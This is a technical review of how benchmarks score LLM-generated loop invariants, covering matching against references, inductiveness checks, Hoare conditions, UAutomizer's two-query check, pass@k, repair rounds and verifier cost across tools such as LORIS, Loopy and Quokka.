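VeriContest's proof task is closer to a test of invariants because it fixes both the code and the specification. In the original evaluation, GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 13.95% with a single attempt. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu et al., October 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, allowing up to ten attempts at each. The model proved 49 of them, 18 on the first attempt. Feedback from the verifier matters, but even the first-attempt rate of 36% on these long proofs is well above GPT-5.5's rate on the full set.

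Serbanuta and colleagues also translated all 1,007 problems in the repository into Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. Claude Opus 5.5 proved every theorem. The translation turns loops into recursive functions, so the invariant becomes a statement that the model proves by induction.

One of their examples shows how much of an invariant a specification can reveal. The program reverses the digits of an integer by repeatedly moving the last digit of `cur` to the end of `res`. The specification defines the right answer with a recursive function that does the same thing, one digit at a time. The main part of the invariant is that applying this function to the current `cur` and `res` gives the final answer. Opus 5.5 had not seen the reference proof, which uses essentially the same invariant, but the specification contained most of what it needed.

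## When an answer counts: correct, inductive and sufficient invariants

DafnyBench and VeriContest accept an answer only if the verifier can complete the whole proof. A test that asks for a single invariant needs another rule, and researchers have used at least four: comparing the answer with a reference, checking that it is inductive, checking all three Hoare conditions, or running a verifier on the program twice, once with the candidate as an assertion and once with it as an assumption. These rules can disagree, so the shares of correct invariants reported in two papers can measure different things.

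The program below is small enough to apply all four rules by hand. The asterisk means the loop can stop or continue at any point, and the variables are mathematical integers, so nothing overflows.

```
x = 0; y = 0;
while (*) {
    x = x + y;
    y = y + 1;
}
assert(x >= 0);
```

The pair (x, y) starts at (0, 0) and then goes through (0, 1), (1, 2), (3, 3), (6, 4) and (10, 5). Each pass adds a non-negative y to x, so the assertion holds. Here are five candidates that a model might propose:

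| Candidate | Correct | Inductive | Sufficient | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `true` | yes | yes | no | also allows x = −1 |
| y ≥ 0 | yes | yes | no | also allows x = −1, y = 0 |
| x ≥ 0 | yes | no | yes | one pass takes x = 0, y = −1 to x = −1, y = 0 |
| x ≥ 0 ∧ y ≥ 0 | yes | yes | yes | the sum of two non-negative numbers is non-negative |
| x = y | no | no | no | the first pass gives x = 0, y = 1; also allows x = y = −1 |

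The formula `true` holds in every state, so it is an inductive invariant of every loop but gives no information about any of them. The candidates y ≥ 0 and x ≥ 0 are the two conjuncts of the full invariant, and each alone fails a different condition.

### Matching a reference answer

Pei, Bieber and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Reason about Program Invariants?*, fine-tuned models to predict invariants from the program text alone. According to Wei and colleagues, a prediction counted as correct if it matched Daikon's output. Daikon runs a program on test inputs, tries a fixed library of templates (such as "a ≤ b") on the recorded values, and reports the statements that no run violated.

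A statement can hold in every test and still be false. Suppose the tests for the example program never run the loop more than three times. The recorded states are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3), and x ≤ y is true in all of them. A tool that reports whatever held would put x ≤ y in the reference with x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0, although a fourth pass gives x = 6 and y = 4. A model that proposes x ≤ y would then get credit for a false statement.

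With this reference, y ≥ 0 and x ≥ 0 match, but `true` and x = y do not. The full invariant matches only if the scoring splits it at the "and". If the tests had never entered the loop, x = y would have held in the only recorded state and could also have been included in the reference.

Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg (2026), in *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection*, measured how often this happens in real software. They took 50 of Daikon's invariants from six large Java projects and mixed them with 50 from their own tool, Oca, which tests statements proposed by GPT-4.1 mini rather than ones built from templates. Two reviewers judged each statement without knowing which tool it came from. They agreed on 89 of the 100, and a third person settled the rest. Of Daikon's 50 statements, 38 (76%) held only because no test happened to violate them, compared with nine of Oca's (18%).

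Those statements describe the start and end of Java methods, not loops, and all 100 come from 19 methods, so the 76% may not apply to loops. But if the rate for loops is close to that, most of the reference answers are wrong. Oca's lower rate makes this a bigger problem for the matching rule, since a model could lose points where it is right and the reference is wrong.

The other fault is that matching rejects equivalent answers. Wei and colleagues give the example of a > 0 and a ≥ 1, which mean the same thing for integers. A solver could fix this by testing whether the two formulas are logically equivalent, but it would still reject good answers because a loop can have several unrelated invariants. In the example program, x = y(y − 1)/2 is inductive:

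x + y = y(y − 1)/2 + y = (y + 1)y/2.

It is also sufficient, since the product of two consecutive integers is never negative. But neither the equation nor x ≥ 0 ∧ y ≥ 0 implies the other. The state x = 0, y = 5 satisfies only the inequalities, and x = 1, y = −1 satisfies only the equation. An evaluation that used either one as its reference would mark the other wrong, although both prove the assertion.

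Daikon's templates also limit what the reference can contain. Arvan and colleagues give the example of a Spring framework method that returns its input unchanged if the input already has the right type. Oca reported this property, while Daikon reported only that the method does not change one field. If a model described what the method does, its answer would match nothing in Daikon's output.

Daikon's output can still be useful. A programmer reading unfamiliar code can benefit from a statement that is probably true, and Pei and colleagues list program understanding and bug finding among the uses they have in mind. Their main result was that the best model's invariants were about as good as those of a dynamic tool with five recorded runs. This measures agreement with a testing tool and gives little indication of how many of the invariants would work in a proof.

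### Inductiveness alone

An evaluation can check the first two Hoare conditions directly, without a reference invariant. Any candidate that passes is true on every run. As Kamath and colleagues point out, the check needs only the loop and what holds on entry to it, not the entire program.

Three of the five candidates pass: `true`, y ≥ 0 and the full invariant. A model could therefore get a perfect score by answering `true` every time. The candidate x ≥ 0 fails, even though it is true on every run and is what the proof has to establish. This rule ranks `true` above x ≥ 0, but most people would say that x ≥ 0 shows more understanding of the program.

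The result also depends on whether the tool checks candidates one at a time or together. In Li and colleagues' setup, Frama-C assumes all the candidates at the start of a loop iteration and then checks each one at the end. If a model submits x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 separately, Frama-C accepts both. A tool that checked them individually would reject x ≥ 0.

Joint checking can also mislead, because a candidate may pass only with the help of a false one. Suppose the candidates are x ≥ 0 and x = y, and one pass through the loop changes x to x + y. If both candidates hold before the pass, the new value is 2x, which is non-negative, so x ≥ 0 passes its preservation check. The check for x = y fails, so a careful tool has to drop x = y and test x ≥ 0 again, which now fails as well. The Houdini algorithm, which Loopy adapts, removes the candidates that fail and rechecks the others until all that remain pass.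 An evaluation that simply counted successful checks would wrongly credit x ≥ 0.

### All three Hoare conditions

Only x ≥ 0 ∧ y ≥ 0 also meets the third condition. When a candidate meets all three, the checker doesn't have to find any further invariant. Li and colleagues apply this rule to LORIS, and the solver checks for the Code2Inv programs are meant to enforce it too.

The rule gives no partial credit. The candidate y ≥ 0 needs only one more short inequality to complete a proof, but it scores the same as `true` and the false candidate x = y. Copying the assertion x ≥ 0 also fails here because it is not inductive. ChatGPT-4o made the same mistake in Li and colleagues' example with the counter j.

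Papers also define "inductive" differently, which makes it hard to tell which rule a score reflects. Pinto and colleagues call a statement inductive if it meets the first two conditions, as y ≥ 0 does. Li and colleagues require an inductive loop invariant to meet all three, which rules out y ≥ 0. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026), whose system checks every candidate with ESBMC, also requires all three. Bhatia and colleagues define a loop invariant by the first two conditions and a sufficient loop invariant by all three, but then call sufficient loop invariants just "invariants" for the rest of their paper.

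### Asserting the candidate, then assuming it

Wei and colleagues use a different rule in InvBench and Quokka. In Quokka, the model chooses a loop and writes one candidate, which goes at the start of the loop body. UAutomizer then analyses two versions of the program in parallel:

1. The first version asserts the candidate. UAutomizer tries to prove that the candidate is true whenever execution reaches it.
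2. The second version assumes the candidate, which stops any run where the candidate is false. UAutomizer tries to prove the target assertion for the runs that remain.

Each query can end in a proof, a refutation or no answer. The results combine as follows:

- If UAutomizer proves both, it has proved the target assertion.
- If it refutes the target in the second query, the target is false, whatever happened in the first.
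- Every other combination is inconclusive.

This check is sound as long as UAutomizer's own proofs and refutations are correct. If both proofs succeed, the first shows that the candidate is never false at that point, so the assumption in the second version never stops a run. Both versions then have the same runs, and a proof for one is a proof for the other. If the second query finds a violation of the target, the original program has the same violation, even if the candidate is wrong, because an assumption can stop runs but cannot create new ones.

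The candidate x = y shows why a proof in the second query is not enough. The assumption x = y holds at the start of the first pass but fails at the start of the second, when y is 1 and x is 0. So every run that finishes makes at most one pass and ends with x = 0. UAutomizer can easily prove x ≥ 0 for those runs, but the proof covers almost none of the program's behaviour. The first query refutes x = y, and the combined result is inconclusive.

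The soundness argument also requires that the candidate read variables without changing them. In C, `x = 1` is an assignment with the value 1, which counts as true. As an assertion it would always pass, but it would also set x to 1 on every iteration, so UAutomizer would be analysing a different program. Wei et al. and Pinto et al. therefore reject candidates that contain assignments or operators such as `++`.

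### How much of the proof the verifier finds

The first query tests whether a candidate is correct, which is a weaker requirement than being inductive. UAutomizer can look for additional invariants while it works on either query. The candidate x ≥ 0 is not inductive, but UAutomizer can still prove it by discovering y ≥ 0 on its own. In the example program, these are the facts that it would have to find for each candidate:

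| Candidate | To prove the candidate | To prove the target, assuming the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| `true` | nothing | x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 |
| y ≥ 0 | nothing | x ≥ 0, which is the assertion itself |
| x ≥ 0 | y ≥ 0 | y ≥ 0 |
| x ≥ 0 ∧ y ≥ 0 | nothing | nothing |
| x = y | impossible | nothing, as few runs remain |

(Other facts would also work, such as the equation x = y(y − 1)/2.)

In the third row, the model only repeats the target assertion, x ≥ 0, which was already in the program. Assuming x ≥ 0 does not by itself prove the assertion, because the assumption applies at the start of the loop body and the assertion comes after the loop. UAutomizer still has to prove that x stays non-negative during the last pass, and that proof requires y to be non-negative.

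The candidate y ≥ 0 is much more useful here than under the Hoare rule. It supplies the one fact missing from the program text, and UAutomizer then only has to try the assertion as an invariant to finish the proof. A verifier that can find simple invariants would accept all four correct candidates, while one that cannot find any would accept only x ≥ 0 ∧ y ≥ 0, as under the Hoare rule.

Pinto and colleagues treat "inductive" and "correct" as the same property and use the first query to test for it. If the verifier finds y ≥ 0, the candidate x ≥ 0 would pass their test even though it is not inductive by their own definition. Their reported rate of correct invariants is therefore best read as the share of candidates that UAutomizer could prove, including any it proved using other invariants it found.

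A model could score well under the two-query rule by always answering `true`. The first query would be trivial and the second would be the original problem, so the model would solve almost exactly the tasks that UAutomizer solves alone. On Quokka's 866 tasks, with a limit of 500 seconds, GPT-5.2 solved 710 without examples in its prompt and 763 with two examples. UAutomizer alone solved all but two of those 763 within the same limit. Always answering `true` would therefore solve about 761 tasks or more, at least 50 more than GPT-5.2 solved without examples. Wei and colleagues avoid being misled by such scores because they also report which tasks UAutomizer could not solve alone and how much time the candidates save.

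The candidate's position in the program can also affect whether it is correct. At the start of the loop body, a model could copy the loop condition and always be correct, because the condition has just been true. In the program from the beginning of this reference, which subtracts 5 from y while y > 0, y > 0 holds at the start of every pass. But it is not a loop invariant in Hoare's sense, because y is 0 when the program tests the condition for the last time. The position makes no such difference in the x, y example, because any state at the loop test can also enter the body. When Wei and colleagues let the model choose from more positions, the number of solved tasks fell slightly, from 710 to 697.

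Changing the verifier had a much larger effect. When Wei and colleagues replaced UAutomizer with ESBMC, the number of verified GPT-5.2 candidates fell from 710 to 455. The drop probably reflects the verification setup rather than the model's ability to describe loops. ESBMC may have failed to find helper invariants that UAutomizer found, and the time limits may also have differed, since Wei and colleagues set each candidate's limit relative to the verifier's own solving time. A count of verified invariants from a two-query test therefore depends on both the model and the verifier.

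### Grades and partial credit

Accepting or rejecting each answer discards most of what the two queries reveal. Pinto and colleagues define a grade that keeps more of it, which they use to select training data for WONDA:

| Grade | First query | Second query | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | refuted | any result | any |
| 1 | proved | target not proved | any |
| 2 | proved | target proved | no faster than the verifier alone |
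| 3 | proved | target proved | faster than the verifier alone |

If the verifier can solve the example program, x = y gets grade 0 and the other four candidates get 2 or 3, depending on how long the verifier takes. If the verifier cannot find any invariants, y ≥ 0 and `true` would drop to 1. Because `true` can reach grade 2 without helping the verifier, Pinto and colleagues separately exclude it from their training data.

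Reporting how many candidates get each grade would show where a model's answers fail, but the scale needs two changes first. It has no grade for candidates that the verifier can neither prove nor refute, which are common. It also gives grade 1 to a correct candidate that leads the verifier to a real violation of the target. That makes sense for collecting proofs for training, but in an evaluation, finding a bug should count for more than an unfinished proof, and Pinto and colleagues describe such candidates as desirable.

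Their main experiment reports separate rates for similar stages. On the 123 hard instances, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Well-formed | Proved correct | Target settled faster than by UAutomizer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.0% | 72.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 58.0% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 100% | 44.4% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 99.2% | 22.8% | 11.1% |

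For GPT-5.2, about 22% of the answers were well-formed but wrong or unproven, and 35% were correct but did not speed up the result. A paper that reported only the 72.4% correctness rate would make the model look about twice as useful as it was. Always answering `true` would have scored 100% in the first two columns.

Textual overlap with a reference invariant is a much weaker form of partial credit. Suppose the reference is x ≥ 0 ∧ y ≥ 0. The candidate x ≥ 0 ∧ y ≥ 1 differs from it by one character but is false before the first pass. The equation x = y(y − 1)/2 looks nothing like the reference, yet it is enough by itself to prove the assertion. The conjuncts x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 overlap equally with the reference, but only y ≥ 0 is inductive by itself. Overlap may be useful for finding near misses to re-examine, but it should not be added to a count of proofs.

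Counting how many Hoare conditions a candidate meets has a similar weakness. The candidate `true` meets the first two, and x ≥ 0 meets the first and third. Both would get two thirds of the credit, even though x ≥ 0 is missing only one inequality and `true` is missing the entire invariant.

### When the verifier gives no answer

A refuted candidate is wrong, but an unresolved one may be correct and too hard to prove in time, as with the nonlinear programs. Quokka's time limit for checking a candidate is 1.2 times what the verifier takes on the original program. If UAutomizer solves a program in 10 seconds, the limit is 12 seconds, and a correct candidate that takes 13 seconds to prove does not count as verified.

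Most failures in Quokka are timeouts, not refutations. Wei and colleagues sort GPT-5.2's failures into four groups:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate refuted | 56 |
| Candidate proved, no answer on the target | 139 |
| No answer on the candidate | 230 |
| No answer on either | 121 |

These add up to 546, which is hard to reconcile with the 156 tasks that GPT-5.2 left unsolved after 500 seconds. The breakdown may count every candidate that failed to beat UAutomizer's time, but Wei and colleagues do not explain the difference. If the breakdown covers all 866 tasks, between 56 and 407 candidates (6% to 47%) are wrong, depending on how many of the 351 unresolved ones are wrong.

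To find out what the timeouts contain, Wei and colleagues examined a random sample of 50 by hand:

| What they found | Cases |
|---|---|
| Candidate identical to the target assertion | 19 |
| Trivial candidate, such as a simple bound | 9 |
| Incorrect candidate | 7 |
| Correct candidate, but the target assertion is false | 6 |
| Strong candidate that was still too slow | 5 |
| Candidate nearly identical to the target assertion | 4 |

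Seven of the 50 candidates, or 14%, were wrong. If that rate applies to all 490 of GPT-5.2's timeouts, about 69 of them involve a wrong candidate. Adding the 56 refuted candidates gives about 125, or 14% of the 866 tasks. Because the sample is only 50, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 22%, which is still far below the 47% that would result from treating every unproved candidate as wrong.

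The model does not necessarily deserve credit for the rest, because in 32 of the 50 cases its candidate was trivial or more or less repeated the assertion, which gave UAutomizer little or nothing to work with. Only the five strong candidates clearly suggest that the verifier was the obstacle. In the six cases with a false assertion, the best possible result was a refutation, and the model had done its part by writing something true.

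UAutomizer can time out even when the candidate is easy to check. In one of the timeouts, the program sums fifth powers and the model proposed c = y, where c and y both start at 0 and increase by 1 on each pass. Checking the two inductive conditions directly would take one line and would not involve the fifth powers. UAutomizer may have run out of time because it was also analyzing the polynomials in the rest of the program.

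Another timeout would have counted as a success under the Hoare rule. In this loop, x and y start at 0, and each iteration adds 1 to y and then adds y to x. The assertion is y² − 2x + y = 0, and the model proposed x = y(y + 1)/2. Wei and colleagues classify this as a trivial variant of the assertion, which is fair because it does not break the problem into easier parts. But the equation is inductive and implies the assertion, so it is a complete proof. Apart from a counter, the loop is the one from Sharma and colleagues' 2013 example, and the equation is equivalent to the invariant their solver accepted. An answer that repeats the assertion can therefore be poor under one rule and still be a complete proof under the Hoare rule, if the assertion is inductive.

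More time resolves some of the inconclusive cases. Quokka with GPT-5.2 solved 710 tasks with a 500-second limit and 761 with a 1,200-second limit, so the extra time resolved about a third of the unsolved tasks. Extending the limit to 1,800 seconds added only two more. The remaining 103 probably need better candidate invariants or a different way of checking them.

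## Counting attempts: pass@k, repair rounds and verifier calls

Most of Quokka's scores come from a single answer per task. Other evaluations allow the model 15 or 50 answers, give it feedback on its errors, or combine pieces of several answers into one invariant. These choices can change a score by tens of percentage points, even with the same model and programs.

### Estimating pass@k

pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers passes the check. The usual way to estimate it is to sample a larger number n of answers, count the c that pass, and calculate

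pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. C(n − c, k) of the possible groups of k answers contain only failures, so the fraction is the chance that a random group has no success in it. If fewer than k answers failed, every group contains a success and the estimate is 1. The score for a suite is the average over its programs.

Suppose 3 of 10 answers pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five answers contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, gives 0.83. It treats 0.3 as the exact success rate, and on average it underestimates pass@k.

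Kamath and colleagues sampled 15 answers from GPT-4 for each program and used them to estimate the scores for smaller k, using a method from Chen and others' 2021 paper on code generation. The gains shrank after about eight answers. At k = 15 the only possible group is the full set of answers, so each program contributes either 0 or 1 and the estimate is noisier.

A high pass@k is useful in loop invariant generation because the checker can find the correct answer among the k, using up to k checks. In many other uses of language models it is of little use, because a person has to find the correct answer. If each answer has a 30% chance of being correct and the tool stops at the first success, a limit of five attempts results in 2.8 checks on average. A program that the model cannot solve takes all five checks, and each may run until it times out.

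The average pass@1 of a suite does not determine its pass@5. Li and colleagues ran LORIS five times on each of their 460 programs, and the first answer in each run, before any feedback, shows how much the two can differ:

| Model | First answers that passed | Programs with at least one passing first answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 45% | 56% |
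| GPT-4o mini | 31% | 53% |
| o4-mini | 30% | 70% |

If GPT-4.1 had a 55% chance of solving every program with each answer, five answers would solve 98% of them. Five answers actually solved 66%, so the model must succeed repeatedly on some programs and fail repeatedly on others. The best model also depends on k, since the reasoning model o4-mini ranks last with one answer and narrowly first with five.

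### Success per program and success per run

LORIS's headline score with GPT-4.1 is 445 of 460 programs (96.7%), where a program counts as solved if any of its five runs succeeds. Of all 2,300 runs, 2,141 (93.1%) succeeded. These two rates resemble pass@5 and pass@1, except that each attempt is a complete run that may include several rounds of feedback.

Of the 159 failed runs, 75 were on the 15 programs that LORIS never solved, and the other 84 were on programs that it solved in a different run. A single run can be expected to solve 93% of the programs.

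The choice can also reverse a comparison. With GPT-4o mini, Clause2Inv succeeds in 82.6% of runs and LORIS in 81.9%, but LORIS solves 431 programs at least once and Clause2Inv 408. Li and colleagues attribute this to Clause2Inv asking the model for single clauses, which a weak model can write consistently but which are not enough for the harder programs.

### Repair rounds are not independent samples

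Many tools send a failed answer back to the model with feedback. The pass@k formula does not apply to the resulting answers because it treats every group of k answers as equally likely, which makes sense only if their order is irrelevant. In a repair sequence, the model writes the third answer in response to the first two failures, so picking three rounds out of five does not give a valid pass@3. A sounder method is to treat the whole sequence as one sample and report how success grows with the number of rounds.

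A repair sequence can also repeat itself. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin, 2025) reports a case where the first candidate failed for n = −1. The model changed it to handle that value, and the new version failed for n = −2. After more such patches, the model returned to its first candidate and started again.

LORIS is designed to prevent this by locating the mistake in the model's reasoning. In the earlier example with the counter j, the model's invariants lacked the bound j ≤ m + 1, and telling the model only that they were insufficient made its answer worse. LORIS instead prompts the model to prove the failed condition step by step. A separate session translates each step into a logical implication, and a solver checks each implication. In the example, the model's proof inferred j = m + 1 from j > m at the loop exit. The solver rejected that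 step, LORIS reported it to the model, and the model added the missing bound.

Li and colleagues checked 108 translated steps by hand and found 90 correct. A bad translation can make the model try to fix an error that doesn't exist, but this only wastes time, because Frama-C still checks the final invariant.

With GPT-4.1, 1,259 of LORIS's successful runs (58.8%) succeeded on the first answer and 882 (41.2%) needed feedback. The first answer failed in 1,041 runs, and LORIS solved 85% of those after feedback. At least one first answer was correct for 305 programs, and LORIS solved another 140 programs only through feedback.

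Li and colleagues did not test whether the same effort spent on fresh answers would have done as well as feedback, but their o4-mini results allow a rough comparison. Problems solved through feedback took 1.19 rounds on average. Each round needs at least three model calls, for the proof, the translation and the new invariant, so the total including the first answer is about 4.6 calls. Five fresh answers take a similar number of calls and solve 70% of the programs, while a single run with feedback succeeds 89% of the time. The failed runs used more calls than this, and calls differ in length, but the gap is wide enough that the feedback probably does more than add attempts.

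Kamath reports a matched comparison on Loopy's 469 programs, with 15 model responses per program for each method. Sampling 15 fresh answers, with the filtering described below, solves 383 programs. Sampling eight fresh answers and then making up to seven repairs solves 398.

Here the feedback consists of Frama-C's error messages and some general advice, such as adding a clause that makes the invariant true on entry. In one program, y has no initial value until the first loop iteration sets it to 9, so the candidate y < 10 fails on entry. The model repaired it to x = 1 ∨ y < 10, where x = 1 identifies the state before the first iteration. The 15 extra programs required additional verifier calls, because Loopy filters again after each repair that fails.

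### Why 78% and 16% do not compare

Akhond and colleagues report that models reach 78% in generating invariants but only 16% in repairing them. The two percentages count different things, so the gap between them is not a direct measure of a difference in ability.

The 78% is a share of problems that GPT-4o solved within 50 answers. The study uses 210 problems in solver notation, sampled from 429 for which earlier researchers had already found an invariant. The results depend heavily on the prompt and on k:

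| Prompt | k = 10 | k = 30 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 19% | 32% | 40% |
| Instructions | 27% | 41% | 49% |
| Solved examples | 61% | 72% | 76% |
| Instructions and solved examples | 57% | 73% | 78% |

The last row leaves out the 53% of prompts that were too long for the model, so it covers only about 99 of the 210 problems. The best score on the full set is 76%.

That score depends heavily on the examples, which Akhond and colleagues chose from the same dataset for their similarity to the test problem. Without examples, the score was 49%. In the pair they print to illustrate the better selection method, the example and the test problem have the same starting values and the same loop. They differ only in the target assertion, which is "y < 1024 or x = 0" in the example and "y < 1024 or x ≠ 1" in the test problem. Since x = 0 implies x ≠ 1, any invariant that proves the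 example also proves the test problem, so the model can copy it. Akhond and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

Akhond and colleagues took the first two wrong candidates for each of the 210 problems, 420 in all, and prompted the model to repair them. When the prompt gave only the error message, which names the failed condition, GPT-4o repaired 6% of these wrong candidates. When it also gave the variable values from the counterexample, GPT-4o repaired 16%. Mistral Large went from 4% to 7%. A few of the repairs only deleted a stray word that had caused a parsing error.

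If each candidate got one repair request, the repair rate is best compared with pass@1, the success rate of a single fresh answer. The study does not report pass@1, but it must lie between a tenth of pass@10 and pass@10 itself, which is 2.7% to 27% with the instruction prompt. The 16% repair rate falls within that range, so the study doesn't show that GPT-4o is worse at repairing invariants than at writing them, though it does show that concrete values help.

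LORIS's rescue rate is much higher: it rescued 1,162 of the 1,578 runs whose first answer failed, or 74%. A stronger model doesn't explain the difference, because LORIS used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model than GPT-4o. LORIS allows many rounds, shows the model C code instead of solver formulas, uses different programs and gives more specific feedback. I know of no experiment that separates the effects of these differences.

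### Assembling an invariant from parts

A failed answer often contains correct clauses. Kamath gives an example where the proof needs x < n inside a loop. Some of GPT-4's answers stated this condition for input = 0 and others for input ≠ 0, but none covered both cases.

Loopy collects the clauses from all the answers and filters them with Houdini (Flanagan and Leino, 2001), the delete-and-recheck algorithm from the previous section. Houdini stops when the remaining clauses prove the assertion, or when they are all inductive but too weak to prove it.

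Kamath and colleagues introduce invariants with a loop that suits a demonstration, for any n ≥ 0:

```
x = n; y = 0;
while (x > 0) { x = x - 1; y = y + 1; }
assert(y == n);
```

Suppose the model's answers contain the clauses x + y = n, y ≤ n and y < n.

1. The clause y < n fails on entry when n is 0, so Houdini deletes it. The other two pass.
2. The remaining clauses pass again. At the exit x ≤ 0, so x + y = n gives y ≥ n. With y ≤ n, this proves y = n.

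If we replace x + y = n with x ≥ 0, the clauses are x ≥ 0, y ≤ n and y < n.

1. Houdini deletes y < n as before. The clause y ≤ n passes, but only because the checker assumed y < n.
2. Without that support y ≤ n fails, since x = 1 and y = n lead to y = n + 1. Houdini deletes it.
3. Only x ≥ 0 is left. It is inductive but does not prove the assertion, so Houdini reports failure.

In the second case, Houdini deletes y ≤ n even though it is true on every run, because the other clauses don't establish that y stops growing. With one more answer containing x + y = n, Houdini would have kept it. After each failed check, Houdini either deletes at least one clause or stops, so it never needs more checks than there are clauses, although the number of possible subsets grows exponentially.

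Houdini can only join clauses with "and". If the proof needs "A or B" and the model generated A and B separately, Houdini cannot combine them into "A or B". Of the 61 programs for which Loopy found no adequate invariant, 44 need an invariant with an "or".

LaM4Inv's bounded model checking discards only clauses that fail on some short run, so it would keep y ≤ n in the second case above. The joined candidate would still fail the solver's check, but the clause could be used if a later answer included x + y = n. Clause2Inv can join clauses with "or" as well as "and".

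Dantas and colleagues describe a pipeline, from a 2024 paper by Pirzada and others, that leaves more of the proof to the verifier. The verifier, ESBMC, uses the inductive candidates as extra assumptions in its k-induction proof and returns the others to the model.

### How much credit the model deserves

With the detailed prompt and 15 answers per program, GPT-4 wrote at least one complete invariant for 293 (62%) of Loopy's 469 programs. Adding Houdini raised this to 383 (82%), and adding repair raised it to 398 (85%). The model's success rate therefore depends on whether Houdini and repair are counted.

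Houdini only deletes clauses, so every clause in its final invariant comes from the model. Clause2Inv also determines how to combine the clauses. In Quokka, UAutomizer may add invariants of its own.

Wei and colleagues argue for testing answers as the model wrote them. They describe earlier tools' filtering and recombination as rescue work, and doubt that increasingly capable models still need it. Quokka therefore takes one candidate at one location and checks whether it helps. This leaves less code that can fail. They also suggest that having to commit to one candidate makes the model choose more carefully.

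The evidence includes LEMUR's 47 hard programs. Quokka and LEMUR were both run on these with GPT-5.2 and a 500-second limit. Quokka solved 24, and LEMUR, which can query the model repeatedly, solved 20. A four-program lead is weak support for the general claim, especially since Quokka also runs its two queries in parallel.

When Li and colleagues added LaM4Inv's filtering to LORIS, the success rate with GPT-4.1 rose only from 93.1% to 93.6%, apparently because good feedback had left few failures for the filtering to fix. With GPT-4.1 mini, the filtering cut token use by about a quarter.

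The case for measuring the whole system is that its users want a proof and have no reason to care whether it took one answer or three. Rejecting an answer because one clause in four is wrong discards correct clauses that a checker can recover with little computation. Tests of raw answers also penalise mistakes unrelated to loops. For example, Pinto and colleagues' prompt requires one invariant for one marked loop, in a single JSON object with exactly two fields, and an otherwise good answer in the wrong format fails.

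The whole system's score is the right one for choosing a tool, but it is less useful for choosing a model, because assembling clauses with Houdini hides much of the difference between models. With Houdini, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 370 programs, 13 fewer than GPT-4. A useful control would be to run Houdini on clauses from fixed templates, without a language model. CLN2INV solved 91 programs without learning, which suggests that this control could solve many of the programs in easy suites.

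### What the attempts cost

Researchers counted solver calls before language models arrived. Ryan and colleagues report these averages per problem for the Code2Inv collection:

| Tool | Solved of 124 | Z3 calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code2Inv | 90 | 16.62 | 266.71 s |
| LoopInvGen | 104 | 3,605.43 | 45.11 s |
| CLN2INV | 124 | 31.77 | 1.07 s |

LoopInvGen made over 200 times as many verifier calls as Code2Inv but finished in about a sixth of the time. LoopInvGen needs little compute for each guess, while Code2Inv trains a neural network between calls. The number of calls is therefore a reasonable measure of how good the guesses are, but a poor measure of the total compute used.

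Tools that call language models use tokens as well as time. Li and colleagues limited every tool to 600 seconds and 150,000 tokens per run. With GPT-4.1, a successful LORIS run used about 11,000 tokens and cost $0.038 on average, while a successful Clause2Inv run used about 2,750 tokens.

These averages leave out failed runs, which tend to take longer. The last column below assumes that every failed run lasted the full 600 seconds. Some will have hit the token limit sooner, so the figures in that column are upper bounds.

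| Tool, with GPT-4.1 | Failed runs of 2,300 | Average time, successful runs | Average time, all runs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause2Inv | 347 | 12.4 s | 101 s |
| LaM4Inv | 354 | 40.5 s | 127 s |
| LORIS | 159 | 55.9 s | 94 s |

LORIS is the slowest of the three when it succeeds, but it may be the fastest overall because it fails less often.

A shared time limit also favors models that respond quickly. Li and colleagues note that o4-mini responds slowly and so gets fewer rounds within the 600 seconds. In a sample of 50 Loopy runs, the language model took 120 of the 186 seconds that an average program needed, and faster servers would shorten that time without any change to the method. Raising the timeout of Loopy's checker, Frama-C, from 3 seconds to 5 or 10 did not change the number of programs solved.

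Wall-clock time can leave out work done in parallel. Quokka's best-of-N runs 2N verifier queries at the same time, two for each candidate. With N = 8 that is 16 queries, so 60 seconds of wall-clock time can mean up to 16 minutes of verifier time. Wei and colleagues saw no further benefit beyond N = 8, where the queries began to compete for processors and memory. Unlike pass@k, best-of-N cannot simply stop at the first correct answer, because a later candidate may give a faster proof.

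Ranking the candidates can reduce the number of checks. Chakraborty and others trained a model for this in 2023, and Kamath and colleagues suggest using it to send only the most promising candidates to the checker. If c of n candidates are correct and the checker takes them in random order, the first correct one comes at position (n + 1)/(c + 1) on average. With 3 correct out of 10, that is 2.75, so ranking can save few checks. With 1 out of 50, it is 25.5, and a perfect ranking would reduce it to 1. Ranking cannot raise the score if the tool checks every candidate, and it saves no checks on a program where all candidates are wrong. Its benefit is visible only when a report gives success for a fixed number of checks.

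### What a comparable report would state

Four of the evaluations above differ in nearly every respect that affects the count:

| | LORIS | Loopy | Quokka | Akhond and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, as named | gpt-4.1 | GPT-4 | gpt-5.2 | GPT-4o (2024-05-13) |
| Fresh answers | 1 per run | 8 | 1, or 8 for best-of-8 | 50 |
| Repair | until solved or out of budget | up to 7 rounds | none | separate experiment |
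| Assembly | none | Houdini | none | none |
| Checker | Frama-C, 5 s per condition | Frama-C, 3 s per condition | UAutomizer, two queries | Z3 |
| Solved means | any of 5 runs succeeds | the run succeeds | the candidate yields a result | any of 50 answers passes |

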